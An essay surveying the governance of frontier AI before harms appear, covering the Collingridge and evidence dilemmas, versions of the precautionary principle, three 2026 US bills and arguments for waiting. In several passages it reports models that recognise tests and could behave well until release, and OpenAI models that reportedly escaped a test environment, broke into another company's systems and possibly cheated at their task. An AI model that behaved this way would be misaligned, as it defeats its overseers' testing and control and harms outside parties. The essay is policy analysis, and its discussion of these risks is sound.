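# Anticipatory governance of advanced AI: acting on foreseen risks before harms appear

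## The problem of acting before harm appears

Anticipatory governance means preparing for a technology's possible effects, and steering them, while they can still be changed. Its tools are foresight, public participation and early rules. Acting before harm appears is an old problem, and it is especially acute for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the systems that run on them. Many of the harms that people fear most from frontier AI have not happened yet, and some might be impossible to reverse if they did.

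Most societies already have two ways of dealing with dangerous products, licensing and lawsuits. Before a company may sell a new medicine, a regulator demands trial results and can refuse a licence based on the harm it forecasts. If the medicine goes on sale and injures people anyway, they can sue, and a court can order the company to pay for the harm they have already suffered. The prospect of paying gives companies a reason to prevent injuries, but that incentive weakens when the damage exceeds anything the company could pay, or when nobody can trace an injury to its source. The weakness of licensing is that the regulator must decide on thin evidence, and patients who would have benefited from a rejected drug seldom find out.

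A government can use both licensing and liability. In September 2026 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, asked for frontier AI licences modelled on those in medicine, aviation and nuclear energy, and for compulsory liability insurance. So the dispute over advanced AI is mostly about how much to do before harm occurs, and on what evidence.

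### The Collingridge dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge set out the standard version of this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Collingridge argued that people can avoid a technology's bad effects only if somebody knows that the effects exist or are coming and somebody can change the technology. These conditions seldom hold at the same time. Early on, control is possible, but nobody knows enough about the harm to justify intervening. Later, "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (Collingridge, quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

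*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) describes Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution, the lead in petrol or the effects on social life. By the time Collingridge wrote, anyone could see these effects, but change had become very hard. Collingridge called the 1908 situation the "prediction horn" of the dilemma and the later one the "control horn".

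Technologies become harder to control as they come to depend on one another, because changing one then means changing many. With cars, that would include roads, refineries and the layout of towns. The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* gives a further reason why waiting brings more knowledge but less control: a technology's effects become evident only as people deploy it, scale it up and build it into economic life, and those same steps make it hard to dislodge.

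The dilemma does not in itself support or oppose regulation. Supporters of early rules quote it, and so does Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018), a post on a blog that favours letting innovators go ahead without asking permission. Collingridge himself doubted that better forecasting would help, because people who make decisions early in a technology's life act under ignorance, meaning that they cannot list all the possible outcomes, let alone attach probabilities to them. He advised preferring decisions that are quick and cheap to correct. Genus and Stirling find that writers on responsible innovation cite the dilemma far more than they engage with the arguments around it.

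Croy found a weakness in that advice. Correctability costs money, and deciding how much to spend on it requires some idea of how frequent and severe the mistakes will be, which is the knowledge Collingridge said was missing. Croy answers that foresight comes in degrees. People in 1990 could not predict everything that would follow from electric cars, but they could predict much more than people in 1908 could about petrol cars. This seems right, and it matters for AI because researchers have worried about some specific failures for years. The prediction side of the dilemma then becomes a question of how much foresight there is about a particular harm and whether it is enough to act on.

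### The evidence dilemma

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem in AI policy the "evidence dilemma". AI systems gain abilities quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work or that do harm, but if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave society exposed to serious damage. The report continues a series that governments began after the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. More than 100 experts contributed, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations, and the report makes no specific policy recommendations.

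Bengio and colleagues share Collingridge's 1980 worry that a technology can become entrenched, but they also worry that the rules governing it can, since a poor rule can outlast the models that prompted it.

Some of the reasons evidence comes slowly are specific to AI. Tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the world, and models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use. Developers also have commercial reasons to withhold what they know. Directly measuring how much a model helps a novice build a biological weapon might violate national security law or the Biological Weapons Convention, so researchers often measure help with harmless procedures instead, such as culturing low-risk bacteria.

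Results also go out of date. Bengio and colleagues recount that early studies of this kind found little or no benefit from AI, though the samples were small and the participants possibly unrepresentative. A later study of newer models without safeguards found that they helped substantially compared with internet access alone. A government that had waited for the early studies would have had results for models that were already obsolete.

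The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which the UN General Assembly established in 2025, restated the dilemma in July 2026 and called it "serious but not insurmountable". It pointed to tests that run models in changing, realistic environments, methods for inspecting a model's internal workings, and monitoring after release. It also conceded that few organisations had spent enough to build such tests. Bengio chaired the safety report and co-chairs the Panel, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than agreement between two unconnected groups would be.

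The Panel's mandate bars it from prescribing policy, but António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, told governments "do not wait" at the launch, according to UN News (2026). That may be good advice, but the dilemma alone does not justify it. Acting early and waiting both have drawbacks, so the advice also depends on the claim that the drawbacks of waiting are greater.

### Two ways to be wrong

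A decision-maker who cannot yet know whether a harm will occur can make two kinds of mistake. They can act against a harm that would not have occurred (a false alarm) or fail to act on one that then occurs (a missed warning).

| | The harm is real | The harm is not real |
|---|---|---|
| **Act** | The measure prevents or reduces the harm, if it works | False alarm: society pays for protection it did not need |
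| **Wait** | Missed warning: the harm arrives and nobody has acted | Society saves the cost of the measure |

Bengio and colleagues describe a case in which a developer had to decide on safeguards without knowing whether its model was dangerous. In 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with heightened safeguards. Its tests had found no definitive evidence that the model had crossed the company's threshold for dangerous knowledge about weapons, but the company could not rule out that further tests would. If the model was harmless in this respect, the safeguards were a false alarm, and their filters probably blocked some legitimate questions from biologists. If it was not harmless, releasing it without the heightened safeguards could have become a missed warning.

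A government that acts before harm appears may never find out whether it needed to. A missed warning leaves victims and usually leads to an inquiry, but when a government acts and no harm follows, either the measure worked or the warning was false. Even a government that acted well can therefore struggle to show that it did, and its critics can always say that the danger was imaginary.

Suppose a measure costs *C* and would prevent damage *D*, which otherwise has probability *p* of occurring. Acting costs *C* whether or not the damage would have occurred, while waiting costs *pD* on average. Someone who wants the lowest expected loss should therefore act when *p* is greater than *C/D*. If the measure costs a hundredth of the damage, it is worth taking at any probability above 1%. If it would prevent only half the damage, the threshold rises to 2%.

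This is why people who agree that a catastrophe is unlikely can still disagree completely about what to do. The model is also crude, because it leaves out the possibility that waiting a year would bring better information, and the difference between reparable and irreparable damage. Collingridge would also have objected to using *p*, since someone acting under ignorance cannot give it a value.

### Which harms people expect

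Many AI harms are already documented, so they do not raise the problem in this form. For example, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, assessed more than 8,000 AI-generated images and videos of child sexual abuse in 2025. The debate over anticipatory governance mainly concerns larger harms: AI-assisted cyber or biological attacks, loss of human control over AI systems, rapid job loss, and concentration of power. By late 2026, these had materialized to very different degrees.

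Cyber misuse was the best-documented risk. Bengio and colleagues, whose evidence stops in December 2025, found strong evidence that criminal groups and state-sponsored attackers were using AI. They cite a developer's report of an intrusion in which AI did 80–90% of the work and humans stepped in only for critical decisions. They knew of no fully autonomous attack in the real world, but incidents in 2026 made that finding out of date. An AI-enabled cyberattack on the scale of a national disaster had been forecast but had not happened.

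A biological attack was also a forecast, though laboratory results supported it. In one study, an OpenAI model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols. But a weapon requires equipment, regulated materials and practical skill as well as knowledge, and experts disagree about how much these other requirements still hold novices back.

Loss of control is harder to classify, because the answer depends on the definition. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for AI systems that operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it, and in February 2026 they judged that current systems lacked the necessary capabilities. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that in July OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into another company's systems, which observers described as the first real-world loss of control. Alan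 Woodward, a cybersecurity professor interviewed in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), thought that the agent had cheated at its assigned task and had not "gone rogue". The episode does not meet Bengio and colleagues' definition, because OpenAI did intervene. By late 2026, there seems to have been a documented case of escape from containment, but none of a loss of control beyond recovery.

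The evidence on jobs was mixed. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites a relative fall in employment of roughly 15% among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, and Danish data showing almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. Rapid job loss across the economy was still a forecast, and forecasts varied widely. Conservative estimates put AI's contribution to productivity at less than 1% over ten years. In one scenario of full automation, output rises about tenfold while labour's share of income drops from around 60% toward zero.

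Power over AI is already concentrated, but abuse of that power is mostly a forecast. According to the Panel, the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025 and China had 15%, while private firms produced 91% of notable models. The Panel warns that this concentration could enable authoritarian capture and undermine democratic accountability. A documented case of abuse would come especially late, because by then the people who had gained the power might be able to block the remedy.

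### Five positions

Five positions on what to do about such harms run through the debate. In practice people mix them.

- Governments should restrict advanced AI until its developers show that it is safe. This draws on strong versions of the precautionary principle, the idea that scientific uncertainty is no reason to put off action against serious or irreversible harm.
- Governments should wait for evidence of harm, and rely until then on existing law and on liability, because early rules are likely to miss their target and hold back useful work.
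- Governments should pay for better evidence now and prefer measures that are easy to reverse, so that they keep their options open while they learn.
- Governments should organise foresight as a regular activity and bring the public into it, an approach that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has turned into a framework.
- Governments and developers should agree in advance what will trigger action, through if-then commitments: promises to take a stated measure if a stated capability or event appears.

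Much of their disagreement is about the terms in the arithmetic above. Supporters of restriction tend to think that *D* is enormous and partly irreversible, so even a small *p* justifies a high *C*. Those who would wait doubt that anyone can estimate *p* for a harm with no precedent, and they expect *C* to grow as rules become harder to change. Keeping options open makes sense only if evidence arrives in time, which is more likely when harm happens gradually than all at once. Triggers likewise work only if somebody can detect the capability before it does damage.

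AI researchers, officials, company leaders and the public may see the same risk quite differently, so another question is whose estimates should count. Any of these positions could be sound in principle and still fail if governments and firms act only after something has gone wrong.

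## The case for restricting advanced AI until it is shown to be safe

Supporters of restriction want developers of extremely capable AI to show first that it is safe, much as drug companies must with a new medicine. The possible harm is wider than with a bad medicine, because a permanent loss of control over AI systems could harm everyone, not just the people who use them, and leave nobody able to correct the mistake.

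### Weak and strong precaution

The best-known weak version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a UN conference on environment and development in 1992. It says that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. This rules out only one bad argument for delay, and a government that accepts it can still decline to act because the measure costs too much or because the evidence is too thin to amount to a threat. Although Principle 15 covers only the environment, its reasoning extends easily to AI. Anthropic's decision to put heightened safeguards on Claude Opus 4 without proof of danger fits that reasoning well.

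Strong versions of the precautionary principle shift the burden of proof. The World Charter for Nature, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1982, says that activities should not proceed where their potential adverse effects are not fully understood. The Wingspread Statement, written by scientists, lawyers and campaigners in 1998, says that the proponent of an activity, not the public, should bear the burden of proof.

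When the evidence is inconclusive, the weak version of the precautionary principle allows a government to act but does not require it to, while the strong version stops the activity until its proponent produces better evidence. Evidence about the worst risks of frontier AI is usually inconclusive, so putting the burden of proof on developers would by itself decide most cases in favor of restriction.

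The effect of such a restriction depends heavily on how much proof of safety it requires. Regulators of dangerous technologies do not usually demand certainty. American rules for airliners, for example, require a failure that would destroy the aircraft to be "extremely improbable", which regulators interpret as about one in a billion per flight hour. Engineers can justify such an estimate because they know how the parts fail and have decades of flight records. Nobody can do a comparable calculation for a frontier model, so requiring the same standard of proof would amount to a ban for now.

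Some researchers think governments should ban certain AI systems. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (2024), Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt and colleagues consider AI agents trained to pursue goals over long periods. If such an agent can tell when it is being tested and has a reason to pass, it can behave well until release. Testing it in a secure environment that differs from the real world would then show little, while giving it real opportunities to do harm would make the test itself dangerous. Cohen and colleagues conclude that governments should not permit developers to build sufficiently capable agents of this kind.

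The premise that models can recognise tests has become more plausible since 2024, because they have become better at it. The argument does not cover every frontier model, and it would weaken if researchers learned to inspect a model's internal workings well enough to predict its behaviour outside the test.

### Choosing by the worst case

The maximin rule offers one justification for stopping an activity on inconclusive evidence. Someone who follows it picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Suppose that building superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, is worth 100 if it goes well and −1,000 if it goes badly, while holding off is worth 10 either way. The worst outcomes are −1,000 and 10, so maximin favours holding off, however unlikely the disaster is. Someone who went by the average outcome would build if they put the chance of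 disaster below about 8%.

Ignoring probabilities is often absurd. In 1975 the economist John Harsanyi gave the example of a New Yorker who must choose between a dull, badly paid job at home and an excellent one in Chicago. Getting to Chicago means taking a plane, which could crash, so a New Yorker who follows maximin takes the dull job.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner accepts that maximin is a bad general rule. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), which deals mainly with climate change, Gardiner asks when it is reasonable, and answers with three conditions from John Rawls and a fourth to keep out far-fetched fears:

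1. The people deciding have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
2. They care relatively little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
3. The other options have outcomes that they could not accept.
4. The outcomes they are considering are realistic, and not merely imaginable.

Harsanyi's traveller fails the first two, since plane crashes have a known and very low frequency and the better job matters a lot.

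For superintelligence, the third condition, that the worst outcome is unacceptable, clearly holds if that outcome is human extinction. The first, that the probabilities can't be estimated reliably, is plausible too. Prominent researchers' estimates of the chance of such a catastrophe run from well under 1% to over 90%, which suggests that nobody has a reliable method. The second, that people care little about the gains they would give up, is much harder to accept. The possible gains include cures for diseases that kill millions of people a year, and people with those diseases care a great deal about such cures. Supporters of restriction can answer that less capable or more specialised AI would supply many of the same benefits, so a ban on superintelligence alone would give up less. That helps their case, but estimating how much less requires another forecast.

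The example also assumed that holding off is worth 10 whatever happens. But if one country holds off and a less careful rival builds the system anyway, the worst outcome of holding off is also −1,000, and maximin no longer favours it. Gardiner's argument therefore supports a restriction that binds every capable developer much better than it supports restraint by one country.

### Risks of ruin

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, Rupert Read and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in *The Precautionary Principle* (2014) while still using probabilities. They are concerned with ruin, a loss from which there is no recovery. Cost-benefit analysis averages losses against gains, which makes sense when whoever loses today can win tomorrow, but not when the loss ends any chance of later gains.

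Suppose that a society repeatedly takes a gamble that raises its wealth by 5% with probability 99% and destroys the society with probability 1%. Each gamble has an expected gain of almost 4%, and after 100 of them expected wealth is about 48 times its starting level. But all of that expected wealth comes from the cases in which the society survives. If each round carries a probability *r* of ruin, the chance of surviving *n* rounds is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, which here is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. With more rounds, expected wealth keeps growing while the chance of survival falls towards zero.

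Taleb and colleagues conclude that nobody should take an action with a suspected risk of global, irreversible ruin without near-certainty that it is safe, and that its proponents must supply the proof. They apply this rule only to harms that could spread through a whole system, which they think excludes nuclear power in general because the damage from a reactor accident is more local.

The arithmetic is right, but the risk of ruin approaches certainty only if *r* does not shrink quickly. If the risk started at 1% and developers learned enough from each generation of models to halve it for the next, the total risk over any number of generations would stay below 2%. Someone who believes safety research is keeping up can therefore accept the arithmetic and still reject the ban. Someone who thinks the risk grows with capability should expect ruin sooner than in the example. Holding off is also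 unlikely to reduce *r* to zero, since pandemics and nuclear war could ruin a society without advanced AI. AI might also help prevent some of these disasters.

Taleb and colleagues applied their rule to genetically modified crops, where its record is not encouraging. In 2016 the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine reviewed the research and found no substantiated evidence that the modified crops then on sale were riskier to human health than conventional ones. Taleb and colleagues would compare this to surviving a few rounds of Russian roulette, which does not show that the game is safe. That is a fair reply to someone who relies only on the track record. But it also means that years of safe use do little to remove a suspicion of ruin once people accept it, so the case for restriction depends almost entirely on what makes the suspicion reasonable to begin with.

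### Does strong precaution forbid everything?

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that strong precaution gives no guidance because, applied consistently, it rules out every option, including doing nothing. Suppose a regulator must forbid anything that might cause serious harm until someone proves it safe. The regulator must forbid a new drug because it might injure patients, but must also allow it because forbidding it might seriously harm the patients it would have saved. Similarly, closing nuclear plants removes one danger but may mean burning more coal.

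Sunstein thinks people miss this because they look at only some of the risks. Vivid dangers come to mind easily, and losses usually bother people more than gains they never had. Someone who can picture a rogue AI may never think of the patients who would go without a drug that AI could have helped discover.

Restricting AI could create catastrophic risks as well as delay its benefits. To enforce a worldwide ban, governments might have to monitor computing closely and coerce countries that refused to join. That could lead to war, or to the concentration of power that many people fear AI could bring. If only careful developers obeyed a ban, careless ones could take the lead.

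Limiting the strong precautionary principle to catastrophic or irreversible harms removes many of the contradictions Sunstein identifies, because a delayed drug is a serious loss but one a society can survive. Taleb and colleagues defend this limit with the example of crossing a road, which is risky but does not endanger humanity. Sunstein largely agrees with the limit. *Laws of Fear* includes an "anti-catastrophe principle" for cases where a disaster is possible and nobody can assign probabilities, though Sunstein still wants regulators to consider what the precautions cost.

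Limiting the principle this way achieves little if every imaginable catastrophe counts. The philosopher Neil Manson pointed out in *Formulating the Precautionary Principle* (2002) that for almost any precaution, somebody can tell a story in which the precaution itself ends in disaster. Gardiner's fourth condition excludes such stories if there is some standard for what is realistic, such as a known mechanism, a laboratory demonstration or a near miss. Loss of control over AI is more realistic by that standard than it was a few years ago, because OpenAI's models escaped a test environment in July 2026. That escape still fell far short of an irrecoverable loss of control.

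Proportionality is the other main reply. In a 2000 communication on the precautionary principle, the European Commission held that precautions should be proportionate to society's chosen level of protection, and that officials should examine the costs and benefits of both acting and not acting and revise measures as new data arrive. Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), divides proportionality into two more precise requirements, consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that the version of the principle that justifies a precaution must not also rule it out. Efficiency means that, among the precautions that meet this requirement, the less costly one is better.

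Suppose a government adopts the rule "prevent any outcome that could realistically destroy civilisation". A worldwide AI ban enforced by threats of war would probably fail the consistency requirement, because war between nuclear powers could realistically destroy civilisation too. A licensing system for the few companies that train frontier models would pass much more easily, at least if rivals elsewhere do not overtake them. If licensing would also prevent the harm, it is better than a ban because it has fewer downsides. But if Cohen and colleagues are right that no test could show certain agents to be safe, licensing would work for those agents only if the regulator always refused the licence.

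Sunstein's objection seems decisive against a principle that covers every serious harm, but much weaker against one that covers only realistic catastrophes. The narrower principle supports restricting AI if there is a credible path from AI to catastrophe and no comparable path from the restriction. Both conditions are factual questions that the principle cannot settle.

### Calls for a prohibition

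In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The leading laboratories did not pause. The institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025), whose signatories include Bengio and the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public buy-in.

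This is strong precaution with something added. A developer could not lift the prohibition by persuading one regulator, since scientists in general would have to agree. And even a system that every scientist thought safe would stay illegal if the public did not want it, which is a requirement of consent and not of safety. (Polls have found considerable support for slowing AI down.)

The statement is only a sentence or two long and does not settle practical problems such as who would declare a consensus. Perhaps the hardest problem is that developers learn what a model can do only after training it, so a prohibition on superintelligence has to rely on something officials can measure beforehand. The usual candidate is the amount of computing power used in training. But developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power, so any fixed limit would gradually stop covering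 the systems it was meant to restrict.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares also want an international halt, but their argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) hardly depends on the precautionary principle. They think superintelligence built with anything like current methods would almost certainly kill everyone, and at that probability an ordinary comparison of expected harms and benefits also favours a halt. The principle matters more to people who put the risk at a few per cent or refuse to estimate it.

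Claims Journal (2026), in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, reports that Public Citizen, a consumer organisation, and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco on 12 November 2026. The groups asked the court to block further development of the most advanced models. Their case relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites the company leaders' own warnings that the technology could threaten humanity.

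The warnings help the plaintiffs, because a company cannot easily dismiss a risk as fanciful after its chief executive has described it. But calling a technology dangerous is not an admission that developing it is unlawful. The plaintiffs also have to prove their case, whereas strong precaution would require developers to prove that their technology is safe. Since 2004, California's main unfair competition statute has also required private plaintiffs to show that they lost money or property. A forecast of extinction seems unlikely to meet that test, though the plaintiffs may have other losses to point to. Campaigners would probably need new legislation to put the burden of proof on developers in general.

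### The three federal bills

Some of the same campaigners were already asking Congress for that. On 16 September 2026, organisations including Public Citizen and the Future of Life Institute sent a letter to Senate leaders. The letter, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), called for binding government safety standards for advanced AI and compulsory independent audits. Their case was only partly precautionary, since they also cited "this summer's wave of multi-agent AI incidents".

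By early December there were three serious bills under which the government could block dangerous AI models. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Don Beyer and Celeste Maloy released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December (Targeted News Service), and Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act a day later. The third was Representative Lori Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published in the AI policy publication Transformer, compares them. In all three, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would run a system for evaluating advanced AI.

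| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | Revised FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who tests** | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
| **What a developer needs before release** | To meet safety standards that the government sets | Approval, as under a licence | No binding federal safety standard |
| **Who may block a model** | The Commerce Secretary | The government, by withholding approval | The government, if the model is dangerous |
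| **Limits on the pace of development** | Officials could require limits on growth in capabilities or in inputs | No direct limit | No direct limit |

MONITOR is the closest to strong precaution, because a developer could not release an advanced model without approval. Hashim and colleagues note that this would in effect write the Trump administration's current approach into law. FRONTIER is the furthest from strong precaution. It sets no binding standard for developers, so the government would probably have to make the case that a model was dangerous before blocking it. SAFE has elements of both, since developers must meet the standards and the Commerce Secretary could also block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

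SAFE's sponsors describe a rather mild burden of proof. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Maloy asks companies to show that "they've done their homework" before their systems go into wide use. A company could do that by following a careful process, which is easier than proving that the system is safe. Jacobs stresses that companies currently write their own rules "while their own models break out of test environments". Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, relies more on history, arguing that Congress failed to regulate social media in time and must not repeat the mistake. The comparison shows that waiting can be harmful, but not which restrictions would work.

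Supporters say independent verifiers would adapt faster than a government agency. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organisation that backs FRONTIER, argues in a statement at Capitol Releases that "trying to write the perfect rules and freezing them in place won't work", and recommends a competitive market of verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes. But verifiers who compete for developers' business may be lenient, as credit-rating agencies were before the 2008 financial crisis. Government evaluators have no such incentive, but the government would have to recruit and keep people with scarce skills.

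When a model is tested may matter more than who tests it. A licence for release does not cover a model that a company uses only internally, and the ARI letter's signatories complained about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models. SAFE would require tests before internal deployment as well. A model could still escape during testing, which is roughly what happened at OpenAI in July.

SAFE would also let officials intervene earlier, while a company is still developing a model. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal office in the Commerce Department, could require companies to stay within limits on how fast capabilities grow or on the inputs to development, and to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues believe this would let CAISI ban fully automated AI research, in which AI systems would improve their successors without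 people. They call SAFE the first bill to address the pace of development directly. A 2025 Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, had asked officials for options, which, according to the text at congress.wiki, could include nationalisation or other ways of "preventing or managing" superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise. None of the three 2026 bills would prohibit superintelligence outright, so they fall well short of the 2025 statement.

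They are still stricter than what Congress was considering a few months earlier. The original FRONTIER Act of July, sponsored by Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, centred on transparency, independent audits and incident reporting, with uniform national standards in place of a patchwork of state rules (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). A Senate draft in September added a power to block unsafe models but would have overridden state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). None of the three December bills overrides stronger state laws, so a state could require more proof of safety than Congress did.

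In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) called the bill much weaker than FRONTIER and argued that it might make it legally harder than it already was to stop the release of a dangerous model.

Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest of the three bills, and they see timing as its biggest problem. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months, or in July 2028 if Congress passed the bill in January 2027. Until then, the government would depend mainly on the emergency power, which Jacobs describes as a way to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". The government would have to identify the danger, and developers would not yet have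 to show that their models met the new standards.

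## The case for waiting for evidence of harm

Supporters of waiting would rely on existing law, lawsuits and people's ability to adapt until someone shows that an AI system is causing serious harm or is clearly about to. They put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict developers, whereas strong precaution puts it on the developers.

People who favour waiting for evidence of harm can still believe that AI is powerful and dangerous. Dean Ball, who co-wrote the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, thinks some form of superintelligence will very likely arrive within 20 years and calls AI-assisted bioweapons research a real threat. He is still sceptical of regulation, and told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that government in a democracy is "sort of meant to be reactive".

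### Permissionless innovation

*Permissionless Innovation* (2016), by the American policy analyst Adam Thierer, is the best-known general statement of this view. Thierer argues that governments should allow experiments with new technologies by default and deal with problems if they develop. His main reason is that people learn what is wrong with a technology, and how to live with it, by using it. A rule that stops them from using it also stops this learning, so the regulator may never discover that the rule was unnecessary.

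Thierer also thinks that policy built around worst cases stops the best cases from happening. In 2013, for example, the US Food and Drug Administration ordered 23andMe to stop marketing health information with its $99 home genetic test. The order protected people the test might have misled, but it also kept others from learning something useful.

Permissionless innovation is less absolute than its name suggests. Thierer explains in *Does Permissionless Innovation Even Mean Anything* (Technology Liberation Front, 2017) that most people who use the phrase mean something like "don't rush to regulate" and accept that government has a role. The book allows some precaution where a rigorous cost-benefit analysis supports it.

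Thierer, however, describes the test for intervening in two ways. One version requires a compelling case that an invention will bring serious harm, and the other requires clear evidence of "actual, not merely hypothesized, harm". A good forecast of harm from AI could meet the first version of the test, but no forecast can meet the second.

In the R Street Institute's *Getting AI Innovation Culture Right*, Thierer applies the idea to AI, saying that governments should treat AI ventures as innocent until proven guilty. Courts accept that this presumption will free some guilty people, because convicting an innocent person is a grave wrong and one freed offender can usually do only limited damage. The comparison works well for an app that gives bad advice, but much less well for a system that might help somebody start a pandemic.

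### AI as normal technology

Thierer's argument would apply to almost any invention. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a case specific to AI in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed societies enormously but over decades and under human control.

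"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes progress in AI methods from building useful products and from getting people to adopt them. Methods can improve suddenly, but most of their effects come later because organisations first have to change how they work. Factories saw little benefit from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, because owners had to redesign the buildings and retrain the workers. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours.

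Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. Epic, a medical software company, made a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which is a good clue to sepsis but comes too late to be useful.

If AI's effects arrive this gradually, governments can watch for harm and respond, and waiting does relatively little harm. Since the argument is about adoption, the rapid progress of models in 2026 does not refute it. But it covers fewer risks than it first seems to, because criminals can misuse AI without the slow reorganisation that businesses need to adopt it. The journalist Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, asked whether AI really is normal. In their reply that May, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary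 Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan say that their argument about jobs rests on slow adoption, while their argument about misuse rests on the balance between attackers and defenders.

On loss of control, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI's risks come mainly from deployment, and that a badly behaved system would fail at minor tasks long before anyone trusted it with important ones. But in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems from a test environment, and caution about adopting a system does not prevent harm it does before it is adopted.

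Narayanan and Kapoor have kept applying their framework in 2026. In a June essay, they argued that AI had not replaced software engineers and would not. In an August essay, they used two case studies to argue that AI agents could not yet do open-ended AI research. The August argument is weaker support for waiting than the history of adoption, because it describes only the models available at the time and agents have been improving quickly.

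### Acting without probabilities

To weigh a measure's drawbacks against the damage it might prevent, a government needs to know how probable that damage is. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody has a sound probability for an AI catastrophe. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car crash from millions of earlier crashes, and a poker player can calculate odds from the composition of the deck. For an unprecedented event, there is no past record or precise model to use. Forecasters have to rely on personal judgement, which is why their estimates vary so widely.

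This objection does not by itself favour waiting, because a government that waits also acts as though *p* were small. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore add two principles. The first is robustness, which means that governments should prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong. The second is that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

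The second principle is the deciding reason against restriction, and it is more a moral premise than a finding about AI. Supporters of restriction can reply that exposing the public to a risk of death also needs justification, and that a developer's confidence in its own system is a controversial belief too.

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system causes disaster by acting against its developer's or user's intent, a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements settled the question. It would have been silly to evacuate cities before taking those measurements. The comparison is imperfect, because finding out whether people can control very capable AI may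 require building it, while observing an asteroid does not make an impact more likely.

### Regulating uses instead of models

Many supporters of waiting accept rules on particular uses of AI, such as deciding who gets a loan, but oppose rules on the underlying models. *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, recommends regulating specific applications case by case because older methods of risk management do not suit general-purpose models.

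Narayanan and Kapoor support this with the example of phishing, in which a criminal tricks an employee into giving away a password. The criminal may ask a model to summarise someone's public profile and then to write a persuasive email. Neither request is malicious, and a marketing department might make both. Only the criminal knows that the requests are for phishing, so a model strict enough to refuse them would also refuse many honest users. Email filters and staff training work better, and they work whether or not the criminal used AI.

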